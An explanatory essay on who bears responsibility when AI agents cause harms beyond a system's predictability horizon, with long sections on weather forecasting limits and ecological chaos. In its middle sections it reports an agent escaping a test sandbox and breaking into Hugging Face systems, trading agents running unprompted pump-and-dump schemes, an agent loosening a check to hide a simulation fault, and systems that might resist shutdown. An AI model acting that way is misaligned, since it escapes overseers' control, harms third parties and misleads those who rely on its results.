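# Holding AI agents responsible for consequences beyond any predictability horizon

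## What is asked when an AI agent's effects cannot be foreseen

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions over many steps with little human direction. Some agents can act inside chaotic systems, in which tiny differences in the starting state grow until the later states are unrelated. Weather is the best-studied example, and markets, epidemics and ecosystems may behave similarly. Beyond a certain time, called the system's predictability horizon, a forecast of its particular state is no better than knowing its long-run averages. An agent's action continues to have downstream effects after that time, changing later events through a chain of other causes, and some of these effects do serious harm. Neither the developer that built the agent nor the deployer that gave it a particular task could have known which harm would occur, or to whom. Most ideas about responsibility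 developed around harms that somebody might have foreseen, and it is not obvious how they apply here.

### Three cases

Three invented cases show the problem.

A pension fund deploys an agent to manage its exposure to wheat prices. In March the agent sells a large position in wheat futures, which are contracts to deliver wheat later at a fixed price. The sale is within the exchange's limits, and the agent spreads it over several hours to avoid disturbing the market. The price still dips slightly. A miller who was about to buy waits a day, a shipowner gives the miller's slot to another customer, and hundreds of other people adjust their plans in turn. In October a grain importer on another continent goes bankrupt, and the towns that relied on it run short of bread.

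An agricultural agency deploys an AI agent to decide where to release a beetle that eats crop aphids. Regulators have approved the species, and the agent picks the valleys an experienced entomologist would have picked. The aphids decline. Eight months later, after an odd run of winds and a late frost, the beetles turn up in a distant district. They crowd out a native hoverfly that used to pollinate the orchards there, and the fruit growers lose their crop.

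A health ministry deploys an agent to decide when to close schools during an epidemic. The agent closes one district's schools a week before the expected peak, on evidence that the ministry's epidemiologists find convincing, and infections fall. The closure also changes who meets whom. A family goes to stay with relatives, and a nurse swaps shifts to mind her children. Four months later, an outbreak kills thirty residents of a care home that the epidemic would otherwise have missed.

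All three acts were lawful, and a careful expert with the same information would have done the same. Suppose also that in each case the harm would not have happened without the act. Nobody living through these events could prove this, which is a separate problem.

### Four senses of "responsible"

To ask who is responsible for the bankruptcy, the lost crop or the deaths is to ask several questions at once. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, start from a list by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who separated the responsibility that comes with a role, responsibility as cause, the capacity to act responsibly, and liability. Their own list has culpability, two duties to explain oneself (a person's duty to other people and a public body's duty to the public), and "active responsibility", a duty to promote shared goals and prevent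 harm. For harms beyond the predictability horizon, four senses drawn from these lists matter most:

- Causation: the act made a difference to whether the harm happened.
- Blame: someone did wrong without a good excuse, and others may fairly resent or punish them for it.
- Compensation: someone owes the victims money or another remedy, whether or not anyone did wrong.
- Watching and repair: someone has a duty to follow what happens after the act and to put right what they can.

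The answers can differ within a single case. In the story, releasing the beetles caused the growers' loss. Nobody deserves blame for the choice of valleys, because no amount of care would have revealed the danger. The growers may still have a claim to compensation, because a legal system can impose strict liability, which makes whoever releases a living organism pay for the harm it does, however careful they were. The agency has staff and traps, and could start looking for stray beetles the week after the release. If it never looks, it deserves blame for that neglect, but not for the release.

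The pension fund could do little to fulfil a duty to watch and repair, because once it has sold, it has nothing left to recall, and thousands of other people's decisions lie between the sale and the bankruptcy. The health ministry, by contrast, can keep adjusting its closures. As a public body, it also owes the public an explanation of why the schools closed when they did, and that explanation could be complete and honest without mentioning the care home.

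### Unpredictable agents and unpredictable worlds

A harm can be unforeseen because the agent did something nobody expected, or because it acted as expected in a world nobody could predict. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias 2004) has two examples that fit this distinction. In the first, a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover by radio, with a signal delay of 20 minutes. A sandstorm hides the ground, and the rover falls into a hole. Matthias thinks that nobody is responsible and that society bears the cost through means such as taxes and insurance, as with other blameless accidents. In the second, the rover steers itself with a program that learns. It stores images of the terrain it has crossed, notes how hard each stretch was to cross, and steers by comparing new terrain with old. This rover also falls into a hole, because of a decision based on experience it gathered after landing. The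 operator gave no command that sent it there, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written.

A rough way to separate the two sources of surprise is to ask whether the harm would still have followed if a careful human expert had been in the agent's place. It would have in the wheat, beetle and school cases, but not in the case of the trading agents mentioned in *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), which learned to run pump-and-dump schemes (pushing up a price in order to sell at the top) without any human asking them to.

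Most writing on AI liability is about agents of this second, surprising sort. Arbel and colleagues explicitly assume that agents will pursue goals in ways their human principals cannot predict. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne considers whether negligence law can deal with agents that escape their instructions. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, see "clearly no regulatory difficulty" where the AI does what its user wanted and expected. That may be right about breaches of regulation, which are their subject, but it does not settle what anyone owes the fruit growers, whose loss came from an agent doing exactly what its user wanted and expected.

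The best-known recent incident also concerns an agent's own conduct. In July 2026, during a security test at OpenAI, an agent escaped its test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, says the agent took roughly 17,600 actions over several days and objects to describing it as having gone "rogue". OpenAI had told the system to pursue advanced exploits, had weakened its refusals, and had relied on containment that failed. Better choices on any of these might have prevented the break-in. In the pension fund case there are no comparable choices to point to, because a better-behaved or better-contained agent would have made the same sale.

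California law already makes this distinction. Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously, as the law firm Baker Botts notes. They may still present evidence about causation and about foreseeability, the legal test of whether a reasonable person would have anticipated a harm of that kind. A Californian pension fund could therefore argue that nobody would have anticipated the importer's collapse, but not that its agent acted on its own.

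The line between an unpredictable agent and an unpredictable world is not perfectly sharp. Matthias points out that a machine that learns while in use takes on the unpredictability of its surroundings. Those surroundings may also include other deployers' agents, which are themselves unpredictable. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues observe in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) that no technical obstacle prevents an AI from trading stocks without human confirmation, using accounts it controls, and that large numbers of such agents may collude or compete in ways that add risk.

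### Who could answer for the harm

The candidates besides the agent itself are the developer, the deployer, and the user, who gives the agent its day-to-day instructions. In the wheat case these would be an AI company, the pension fund and one of its portfolio managers. Reed and colleagues divide the chain a little differently, with "deployers" who adapt a model and "users" such as banks that run it, but their main point still applies. Developers know their models' limits but not how others will use the models, while the organisations that use them know the task but may not know about failure modes the developer has found. For an unpredictable agent, this suggests making the parties share what they know, though sharing would not have saved the care home, because nobody had the missing knowledge.

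Three Harvard scholars, Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, propose to sort AI systems as medieval English law sorted dogs, foxes and wolves. Farrar (2026) writes in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* that they consider how dangerous a system is and whether any person or organisation can answer for it. A hospital's triage system counts as a pit bull because it is risky but has an owner. A self-funding network of agents beyond anyone's control would be a wolf. The agents in the three cases all have owners, so it is easy to find a defendant but hard to say what the defendant should answer for.

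### The responsibility gap

Matthias named the problem of the learning rover the "responsibility gap". The argument starts from the premise that people are responsible only if they know the relevant facts and have control over what happens. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual determines who has that control. An operator who runs the machine as specified is responsible for the results, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine departs from the specification. A learning machine changes its own rules while it works, so neither party can predict what it will do in a given situation, and neither can justly be blamed. Society wants the work such machines do and will not give them up, which leaves a class of harms for which no human is responsible.

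Philosophers disagree about how new or how serious the gap in culpability is. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that it predates learning machines, since bureaucracies and corporations also produce it whenever so many people contribute to an outcome that no one is clearly at fault. They still think it matters, because people who can always excuse themselves have less reason to take care, and victims are less likely to be compensated. So-called deflationists reply that existing institutions can handle the remaining cases.

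Matthias remarks in passing that a manufacturer may know how its lifts perform on average, but that this does not rule out errors and so does not help decide who is responsible. The same applies to chaotic systems such as markets and epidemics, where people who deploy AI agents have only long-run averages to go on beyond the range of the forecast. Matthias seems right about blame but dismisses averages too quickly where compensation is concerned, because insurers use them to set premiums.

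Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, turn the gap into a theorem. They lay down four conditions for sharing out responsibility among individuals:

- Only parties who contributed causally bear any.
- No party bears more than its capacity to predict allows.
- For every type of outcome, at least one party bears a share that is more than trivial.
- The shares add up to the whole.

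Under certain assumptions about how agents choose, they prove that no scheme can meet all four once the agents' autonomy passes a threshold and humans and agents influence one another in a loop. They measure autonomy by multiplying how often an agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve by how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. The ministry would have approved the closure and the fund would have approved the sale, so the agents' autonomy by this measure is close to zero and the theorem does not apply.

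The conditions still conflict in a simpler way when applied to a single harm. If nobody could predict the harm, and nobody may bear more responsibility than they could predict, then nobody bears any, and the shares cannot add up to the whole. Either nobody is responsible for some harms, such as the loss of the rover in the sandstorm, or someone is responsible for more than they could foresee. The first conclusion is hard to avoid for blame, but the law could still make someone pay compensation for a harm they could not foresee, and much of the legal argument is about whether it should.

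### Whether an AI agent can itself bear responsibility

DeBardeleben argues that when no human can be held responsible, the agent cannot be either, at least today, because predicting consequences is different from bearing them. A software agent may predict that loosening a numerical check will hide a fault in a simulation, and loosen it anyway because the deployment rewards finished runs. A human scientist who did this would risk their career, but the agent has no career or professional standing to lose, and prison cannot deter it. Engineers who retrain it afterwards are repairing an artefact, and the institutional consequences fall on the people around it. DeBardeleben allows that future systems might come to care about their own survival, but doubts that anyone should want this, since such a system would have reasons to resist shutdown and conceal its faults.

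Arbel and colleagues take the opposite side. They compare holding only humans liable for what AI agents do to holding only the employer liable when a shop employee commits murder. The employee knows the plan and can easily drop it, and an AI agent is often in the same position. They propose an "algorithmic corporation", which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. Agents need money and computing power for almost any goal, so the agents running such a corporation would take care not to lose its assets in damages. The argument does not require the agents to be conscious.

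Leibo and colleagues reach a related view from maritime law, which lets a court arrest a ship and sell it to pay a judgment when the owner is out of reach. They have in mind agents that pay their own server costs and outlive their owners. When an agent has an owner, they suggest a fund modelled on the Roman *peculium*, money a slave owner set aside for a slave's business, which capped the owner's liability.

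Resistance to legal personhood for AI is strong. Jason Allen and Florian Gamper, whose paper appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026), reject both legal personality for AI and the view that AI systems are mere tools. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) call personhood for frontier AI systems unjustified and disastrous. James (2026) reports in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* that a state representative is introducing a bill to confirm that AI cannot be a person or be used to avoid criminal liability.

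Deterrence is a much weaker reason for giving AI agents legal identity when harms lie beyond the predictability horizon. A penalty changes a choice only if the chooser can connect the two. If an algorithmic corporation had managed the wheat, it might have lost money over the importer's collapse, but in March the risk of that loss gave no reason to sell in the afternoon rather than the morning. At most, the risk could have made the agent trade less.

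A pool of money can compensate the fruit growers even if no one could have foreseen their loss, but it is hard to make sure that the pool is large enough. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank, in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), points out that owners could create AI entities at almost no cost and split their business among many with hardly any capital. Many entities would also run on the same model, so one defect could make them all fail at once. Zucca would add up liability across entities under common control and make developers pay for defects in their models. The second rule would not help the fruit growers, because the model that chose the valleys had no defect. They could claim only against the entity that released the beetles and any others under the same control.

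## What a predictability horizon is, and how far ahead weather can be forecast

Whether anyone could have foreseen the stray beetles or the importer's bankruptcy depends partly on how far ahead the system involved can be forecast. Meteorologists have studied this question since the 1950s, and their usual answer for weather is about two weeks. The evidence for this well-known figure is not entirely clear-cut, and results from AI weather models have recently reopened the debate.

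### How a small error grows

A forecast starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's present state, and the estimate is always slightly wrong. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, studied small sets of equations that contain no randomness at all. He found that slightly different starting states could still evolve into considerably different ones. In a system of this kind a small error δ₀ grows roughly exponentially, so that after time t it has become

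δ(t) ≈ δ₀ e^(λt)

Here λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which two nearly identical states move apart. Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, give its exact definition as

λ = lim(t→∞) lim(δ₀→0) (1/t) ln(δ(t)/δ₀)

The inner limit shrinks the starting difference toward zero, and the outer limit averages its growth rate over infinite time. If λ is positive, the system is chaotic.

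To find the predictability horizon, a forecaster chooses the largest error Δ that still leaves the forecast useful and works out when the error will reach it. Setting δ₀ e^(λT) equal to Δ and taking logarithms gives

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

Suppose errors double every two days, which makes λ about 0.35 per day, and the forecast stays useful until the error has grown a hundredfold. The logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so T is about 13 days. With instruments ten times as accurate, the error can grow a thousandfold before the forecast stops being useful, but this adds only about 6.6 days, and each further tenfold improvement adds the same. A 60-day forecast would need measurements some ten million times as accurate as the original ones. By this formula there is no final limit, but the accuracy needed for each extra week soon becomes impractical.

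The same arithmetic applies to two worlds that differ only in whether an agent acted on a given morning. The starting difference is the immediate effect of the act, and T is the time until the two worlds are no more alike than two chosen at random. A smaller act takes longer to have this effect, but not much longer. If differences double every two days, an act a thousand times smaller takes about 20 days longer.

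The exponent is an average, so errors on a particular day can grow faster or slower. In *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, the Oxford physicist Tim Palmer (2024) illustrates this with Lorenz's best-known model, which has three equations and switches irregularly between two regimes. A small ring of nearby states hardly spreads from some starting points, but from a point midway between the regimes it soon covers both, and the forecaster can no longer tell which regime the system will be in. Palmer notes that, for the same reason, weather is sometimes predictable for longer than its average limit and sometimes for less.

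### Why better data buy less and less time

The exponential formula works only while the error is small compared with everything else in the system, and the atmosphere contains motions of very different sizes. *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) points out that low-pressure systems thousands of kilometres across last for several days, while clouds change within minutes or hours. In the 1972 talk that popularized the butterfly effect, Lorenz put the doubling time for errors in large weather systems at about three days. Errors in clouds double faster, and errors in the eddies inside the clouds double faster still. All these motions affect one another, so an error that begins in an eddy eventually reaches the weather system around it.

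On this basis, Lorenz had proposed in 1969 that in some fluids, two states that differ by a small observational error will, within a finite time, become as different as two states picked at random, and that making the initial error smaller cannot lengthen that time. Palmer calls this "the real butterfly effect". It is a stronger claim than the one about the three-equation model, where a forecaster with sufficiently accurate data could forecast as far ahead as they liked.

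A standard argument from the theory of turbulence shows where the finite limit comes from. Eddies of size ℓ move at a speed proportional to ℓ^(1/3). The time an eddy takes to turn over is its size divided by its speed, which is proportional to ℓ^(2/3). Halving the size therefore multiplies the turnover time by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63. Valadão and colleagues recount an argument, due to Lilly, that an error at one scale spoils the next larger scale in about one turnover time. The total time an error needs to climb from the smallest eddies to the largest weather systems is then a sum over all the scales between. If the largest scale contributes 5 days, the sum is

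5 + 3.15 + 1.98 + 1.25 + … = 5 / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days

A forecaster with accurate data only on the largest features, 1,000 kilometres across, can predict the weather 5 days ahead. Observing features half that size adds just over three days, and halving the size again adds about two. After ten halvings, when the smallest observed features are about one kilometre across, perfect knowledge of everything smaller would add only two hours. Palmer set out the same kind of series in *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect*. His later article has a simpler version, in which each halving of a weather model's grid boxes adds half as much time as the one before. A model that was accurate for 7 days would then reach 14 days with infinitely small boxes.

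Valadão and colleagues connect this result to the Lyapunov exponent by letting the growth rate depend on the size of the error. For errors larger than the motion of the tiniest eddies, the rate is proportional to 1/δ², and the horizon becomes

T ≈ (T₀/U₀²)(Δ² − δ₀²)

where T₀ and U₀ are the turnover time and speed of the largest eddies. Once δ₀ is much smaller than Δ, shrinking it further barely changes the difference between their squares. The exponential formula does return for errors smaller than the tiniest eddies' motion, but no conceivable model of the atmosphere will resolve those eddies. Below them, the random motion of molecules keeps adding uncertainty that no instrument can remove.

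The same team also used a simplified model of turbulence to test a disturbance close to that of a literal butterfly. They disturbed the flow at a scale where viscosity dominates, and the disturbance shrank, sometimes by several orders of magnitude, before it grew. They conclude that a butterfly could in theory change the weather, although its trace may first become indistinguishable from molecular noise. Whether the butterfly would have caused a particular storm is a separate question.

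Researchers disagree about how much the 1969 result proves. Shen and colleagues, in an entry on Encyclopedia.pub, object that both of Lorenz's models omit processes that matter in the real atmosphere, and so cannot establish its predictability limit. This is a good reason to distrust any specific number of days derived from the models. It is a weaker reason to doubt that the gains from better data diminish, because detailed simulations of the atmosphere show this too.

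### Where the two-week figure comes from

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) traces the two-week limit to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, though people usually credit Lorenz. Charney's group found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the global atmosphere, and extrapolating from that rate suggested a limit of about two weeks. Errors would double just under three times in that period, so the estimate implies that a forecast becomes worthless once its error has grown about sevenfold. The estimate used a simple growth rate from one crude model and did not depend on the argument about small scales.

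The figure has survived partly because it can refer to either of two limits. The practical limit is how far ahead forecasters can predict the weather with today's data and models, and the intrinsic limit is how far ahead they could predict it with nearly perfect ones. *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) explains why today's forecasts do not reach the intrinsic limit. Tiny errors grow first in storms and heavy rain, where they can disrupt the pattern of clouds within 6 to 12 hours. They then spread outwards through waves in the air and finally distort the large weather systems. Current forecasts skip the early stages because they begin with errors large enough to distort the large systems directly. By one earlier estimate, initial errors would have to fall to about 10% of their present size before growth from the small scales became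 the main problem.

Better data can therefore still improve forecasts. Vonich and Hakim cite a 2019 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which cutting the initial error tenfold extended useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. Other researchers have run detailed models twice from almost identical states and found that the differences between the runs stopped growing after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

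Wei Zhang and Zoltan Toth gave a far longer estimate, telling Physics World in *How far ahead can we predict the weather?* that the limit could be as much as 129 days, give or take a week. They assume that incoming sunlight carries random noise that gradually erases information about the starting state, and that no predictability remains once new energy has replaced all the energy in the atmosphere. The second assumption, which Toth says came to the team intuitively, takes the place of assumptions about how tiny errors grow. Their estimate is an upper limit and doesn't provide a way to forecast anywhere near that far ahead.

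The practical limit at the time matters more than the intrinsic limit for judging what a deployer should have known. But the practical limit can change, so a harm that was unforeseeable in one decade may be foreseeable in the next.

### Thirty-day hindcasts

In Vonich and Hakim's own experiment, simulated weather stayed accurate for much longer. They used GraphCast, a machine-learning model that simulates the world's weather in six-hour steps, and ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. For each starting time in 2020, they ran GraphCast forward and compared the result with the actual weather. They then calculated how each number in the starting state had contributed to the error, adjusted the numbers slightly, and ran the model again. They repeated this many times, beginning with two-day runs and gradually lengthening them.

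Across the 732 starting times, the average forecast error at ten days fell by 86%, and the smallest improvement was 77%. The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in such reconstructions. For 61 of the starting times, Vonich and Hakim fitted the starting state to up to 32 days of subsequent weather. They measured how long the forecasts stayed accurate with the anomaly correlation, which compares a forecast's departures from normal weather with the real departures. A perfect forecast scores 1, and forecasters commonly treat 0.6 as the lowest useful score. For the large-scale pressure pattern, the score stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days and was statistically significant for 33 days.

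These runs are hindcasts, because Vonich and Hakim chose each starting state by looking at what happened afterwards. Somebody who knew October's wheat prices could do much the same with a model of the grain market, adjusting the estimates of March's stocks until the model predicted the importer's bankruptcy. That might show that the model could produce the right outcome, but it would not have helped anyone in March, when countless other estimates of the stocks looked equally good and led to other outcomes. Vonich and Hakim say that good starting states exist, but that finding them in real time remains an open problem.

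The precision they needed suggests how hard that problem is. Longer runs required finer adjustments. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, more than any thermometer or satellite can measure in the atmosphere, but with it, fitting to more than 14 days of weather brought diminishing returns. They had to use 64-bit arithmetic for the month-long runs.

It is also doubtful how much the fitted states reveal about the real atmosphere, because adjusting the starting state may correct an error in the data or introduce a new one that happens to cancel a fault in GraphCast. Vonich and Hakim tested this by running a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, from the same states. Its error fell most at four days, by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast.

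In a follow-up study, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting state unchanged and fitted a small correction to GraphCast's internal weights for each of 36 dates. This cut the ten-day error by 76%, compared with 79% from adjusting only the starting state and 80% from adjusting both. Because adjusting the model works about as well as adjusting the starting state, the improvement from adjusting the starting state does not show that it was the source of the error.

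They then used Pangu-Weather as a check, accepting a change to the starting state only if it improved both models' forecasts. The benefit to GraphCast from the new starting states alone fell from 79% to 31%, while the benefit to Pangu-Weather rose from 14% to 21%. Much of the original gain was probably specific to GraphCast. Vonich and Hakim now say they are unsure whether the 30-day result is evidence of a longer intrinsic limit, because they cannot tell where a meaningful fit ends and overfitting (matching the accidents of one sequence of weather) begins. Their doubts seem justified, since the 33 days may measure how closely a flexible model can follow weather that is already known.

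### AI weather models without the butterfly effect

If errors grow more slowly in GraphCast than in the real atmosphere, it is a poor guide to how far ahead weather can be forecast. Selz and Craig compared six AI models, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, with a physics-based model named ICON. They started each model from five states that differed by only a thousandth of the usual uncertainty. In ICON, the differences grew quickly in stormy regions and reached the largest weather patterns after about two weeks. None of the AI models reproduced this in a physically consistent way. Some showed no rapid early growth, which would imply that better data could extend the forecast without limit. In the others, the early growth came from numerical noise, and in some of these it depended on the type of processor. The runs covered the whole globe but used a single starting date in June 2021.

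Selz and Craig suspected the training data, and Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, identify the relevant property as coarse-graining. AI weather models learn from snapshots taken hours apart on a grid with a spacing of tens of kilometres, which leave out the small, fast motions where errors grow quickest. A network can learn the average effect of clouds on large weather systems without following any individual cloud, so it avoids the errors that come from getting individual clouds wrong.

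They tested this explanation on a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, for which they could supply complete data. They trained 12 networks of identical design and varied only the training data. The network trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well, and its errors grew slowly. The network trained on the complete data had rapid error growth like that of the true system, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. In the coarsely trained network, the Lyapunov exponent of the slow variables was about an eighth of its true value. By the horizon formula, the atmosphere that network simulates would be predictable about eight times as far ahead as the true system.

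Hassanzadeh and colleagues found a similar trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which consists of four networks with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. When they ran each network on its own, the anomaly correlation stayed above 0.6 for 9.3 days with the 24-hour step but for only 2.0 days with the 1-hour step. As the step shrank, tiny differences began to grow almost as they do in ICON.

They do not claim that the one-hour network has the real butterfly effect. Its early errors did not reliably grow fastest where it was raining, as they do in physics-based models, and at the smallest scales its forecasts came to differ from one another by more than the variation in ERA5, its training data, could explain. Its forecasts might also be worse simply because it takes 240 steps to make a ten-day forecast, while the 24-hour network takes 10, so small faults have many more chances to accumulate. The toy atmosphere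 is better evidence about error growth, because errors in the networks that never saw its fast variables generally still grew slowly even at the shortest time step.

Vonich and Hakim had suggested instead that small-scale errors may affect large weather systems only weakly, so the AI models are right to ignore them. This was a reasonable inference from hindcasts that followed the real atmosphere for a month, but possible overfitting in those hindcasts weakens it considerably.

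An AI agent could use one of these models to predict the effects of a small action by running the model twice, once with the action and once without, and comparing the results. In most of these models the two runs would stay alike for too long, and the agent would conclude that its action made almost no difference. The same model might still forecast next week's weather very well, so accurate forecasts are weak evidence that a model can trace an action's downstream effects.

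### What remains forecastable past the horizon

When a single forecast becomes unreliable, forecasters can still estimate probabilities. They run an ensemble, typically about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states, and look at how far the results spread. A narrower spread means the atmosphere is in a more predictable state. Weather apps get their chance of rain from ensembles. Palmer describes how relief agencies use them too. The agencies used to wait for the disaster because single forecasts were too unreliable to act on. Now they decide in advance what probability of an extreme event justifies the cost of acting, and they send food, medicine and shelter once the forecast probability reaches that threshold.

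Averaging an ensemble's forecasts cancels some of their random errors. Vonich and Hakim cite a 2015 finding by Buizza and Leutbecher that ensemble forecasts keep some skill for up to about 23 days. Eventually the forecasts differ from one another as much as the weather on randomly chosen days in the same season, and the ensemble provides no information beyond the historical records.

Meteorologists call the period between two and six weeks ahead the "predictability desert". *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) explains that the atmosphere's starting state has by then lost most of its value for forecasting, while the slower parts of the climate system do not yet provide a strong and reliable signal. Forecasters can still estimate a shift in the odds of some total or average, such as the chance that a season's rainfall will exceed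 a given amount. The information comes from things that change slowly, including ocean temperatures, sea ice and large patterns of tropical weather. One such pattern is the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a band of cloud and rain that moves eastwards around the tropics over several weeks. The AI model FuXi-S2S extended useful forecasts of it from about 30 days to 36.

FuXi-S2S makes its ensemble by adding learned random changes inside the network as it runs, so it does not depend entirely on small starting differences growing as they should. Dong and Mengaldo (2026), in *S2S-JEPA*, instead train their model to predict only the slowly varying parts of the weather. Their model performs about as well as the leading physics-based ensemble, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), and beats it on several measures in weeks five and six.

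Further ahead still, a well-calibrated forecast matches the long-run statistics of the climate, which are shifting as the world warms. A model can keep producing realistic weather after this point. *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (Lehmann et al., 2026) found that AI models that remain stable in long runs generate new sequences of weather. Each sequence is an example of what the weather might do. A large collection of them can give useful odds, but no single sequence is a forecast for a particular date.

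The beetles reached the orchards eight months after their release, well beyond even the 129-day estimate. No forecaster could have told the agent when the late frost would come or which way the winds would blow before it. The agent could have worked out from regional records how often late frosts occur, but not that this one would follow winds that carried the beetles to that district.

The weather has no single predictability horizon. *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (2025) lists what a horizon depends on, including the model, the starting state, the precision of the calculation and the size of error that the user will accept. In Vonich and Hakim's hindcasts, the limit was 27.5 days if the forecast's score had to be useful and 33 days if it only had to be significant. The choice of forecasting model can matter more, as the four Pangu-Weather networks show. George Craig wrote in slides for an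 ECMWF workshop that "predictability depends on what you predict". The position of individual clouds may be unpredictable after half a day, the pressure pattern over a continent after a week or two, and the Madden–Julian Oscillation only after five weeks. A deployer who says that a harm lay beyond the horizon therefore has to specify which quantity they mean, how large an error they would have accepted, and whose forecast they could have used. The agricultural agency would be right that nobody could have predicted the date of the frost, but wrong to claim that nobody could have predicted the chance of a frost that spring.

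## How far ahead markets, epidemics and ecosystems can be forecast

The two-week figure for weather depends on conditions that other systems may not share. The physics of the atmosphere stays the same from year to year, instruments measure the atmosphere all over the world, and forecasts don't affect the weather. Ecologists can rarely count more than a few of the species in a place, and new species keep arriving. In epidemics and markets, the people whose behaviour decides the outcome also read the forecasts and may change what they do in response.

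### Plankton in a tank

*Chaos in a long-term experiment with a plankton community* (Benincà, Huisman and colleagues, 2008) provides one of the clearest measurements of a predictability horizon outside meteorology. The experiment used a plastic tank holding 90 litres of Baltic seawater, with bacteria, algae and the tiny animals that eat them. Researchers kept the temperature and the daily cycle of light constant, and counted the organisms, sorted into ten groups, twice a week for 2,319 days. Despite these stable conditions, the populations varied by several orders of magnitude.

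The team trained a neural network to predict each group's numbers from its own recent numbers and those of its predators and prey. The predictions accounted for 70 to 90% of the variation in most groups a few days ahead, but much less at 15 to 30 days. Chaos would cause such a decline, but so would random shocks to a non-chaotic system. The team therefore compared the network with the best linear model, which cannot produce chaos, and the network did significantly better after only a few time steps.

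They also estimated the Lyapunov exponent in two ways. For the direct estimate, they searched the record for moments when the tank was in nearly the same state and measured how quickly the later states diverged. This gave an average of 0.057 per day. Random noise also makes similar states diverge, so they made a second estimate from a model fitted to the data, which gave 0.04 per day, with a lower bound of 0.03.

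At these rates an error doubles every 12 to 17 days, compared with two or three days for large weather systems. Over 30 days it grows only three- to sixfold. The plankton horizon is therefore short mainly because the forecasts start with large errors. By the horizon formula, reducing the initial error to a tenth would extend the horizon by 40 days or more, compared with less than a week in the weather example. This assumes that very small errors in the tank grow at the same rate as the ones the team could measure. Nobody has shown that they do, and in the atmosphere very small errors grow faster than larger ones.

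The ecological forecast horizon also differs between species. *The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants* reanalyses the tank data, counting a forecast as useful as long as it accounts for at least 60% of the variation. Small organisms all had short horizons, while larger organisms' horizons varied widely. Organisms with more links to others in the food web had somewhat shorter horizons.

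For the plankton, 15 to 30 days is 5 to 15 generations, and Benincà and colleagues suggest that many other food webs may lose their predictability over a similar number. For a beetle that breeds twice a year, that would be two and a half to seven and a half years, but the growers lost their crop after only eight months. If the suggestion is right, the agricultural agency cannot defend itself by pointing to chaos in the food web, since the winds and the frost were much harder to forecast than the beetles' breeding. However, the plankton lived in a closed tank under constant conditions, which are very different from those in an orchard.

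### How common chaos is in wild populations

Rogers, Johnson and Munch (2022), in *Chaos is not rare in natural ecosystems*, looked for chaos in 172 records of wild populations, each with 30 to 197 observations. They first tested six detection methods on simulated populations that they already knew to be chaotic or not. Three methods either missed chaos or falsely reported it more than half the time, so they dropped those. Using the other three, they classed 34%, 41% and 51% of the real records as chaotic.

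The team relied mostly on the 34% figure, which comes from a method that fits a model to each record and calculates the Lyapunov exponent from the model. In the simulations, this method wrongly classed only 4% of the non-chaotic populations as chaotic, but it missed 29% of the chaotic ones. It classed 81% of the plant plankton records as chaotic, 43% of the insect records and 16% of the mammal records.

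An earlier survey found chaos in only one of 634 population records. Most such surveys assumed that a population's next size depends only on its present size, so the effects of predators and competitors looked like noise. When Rogers and colleagues built the same assumption into their preferred method, the share of records classified as chaotic fell from 34% to 9.9%.

For the plankton tank, the exponent of 0.04 is better supported than the direct method's 0.057, though both lead to much the same horizon. The direct method was among the three that failed, because it reported chaos in 66% of the simulated populations that had none. *Spatio-temporal pattern formation of living organisms at the edge of chaos* also states that the method cannot tell chaos from noise.

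Short records can also hide chaos. *Ecological systems in a modeling perspective* (Lindström, 2026) analysed a population of cells living on a limited nutrient. Its growth is nonlinear, which is necessary for chaos, but not chaotic. Even with a few hundred counts, an exceptionally long record in ecology, standard statistical tests detected the nonlinearity only when the record included enough periods of low population. This suggests that surveys miss some chaos. More directly, when Rogers and colleagues cut their chaotic records to 30 observations, 42% no longer appeared chaotic.

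The one-third share could instead be too high, because many of the records come from the same places. Nearly all the plankton records, for example, came from one location. Counted by location, 12 of the 57 locations were chaotic, or 21%. Either share is high enough that an agency releasing an insect should not assume the surrounding populations will settle into a steady state.

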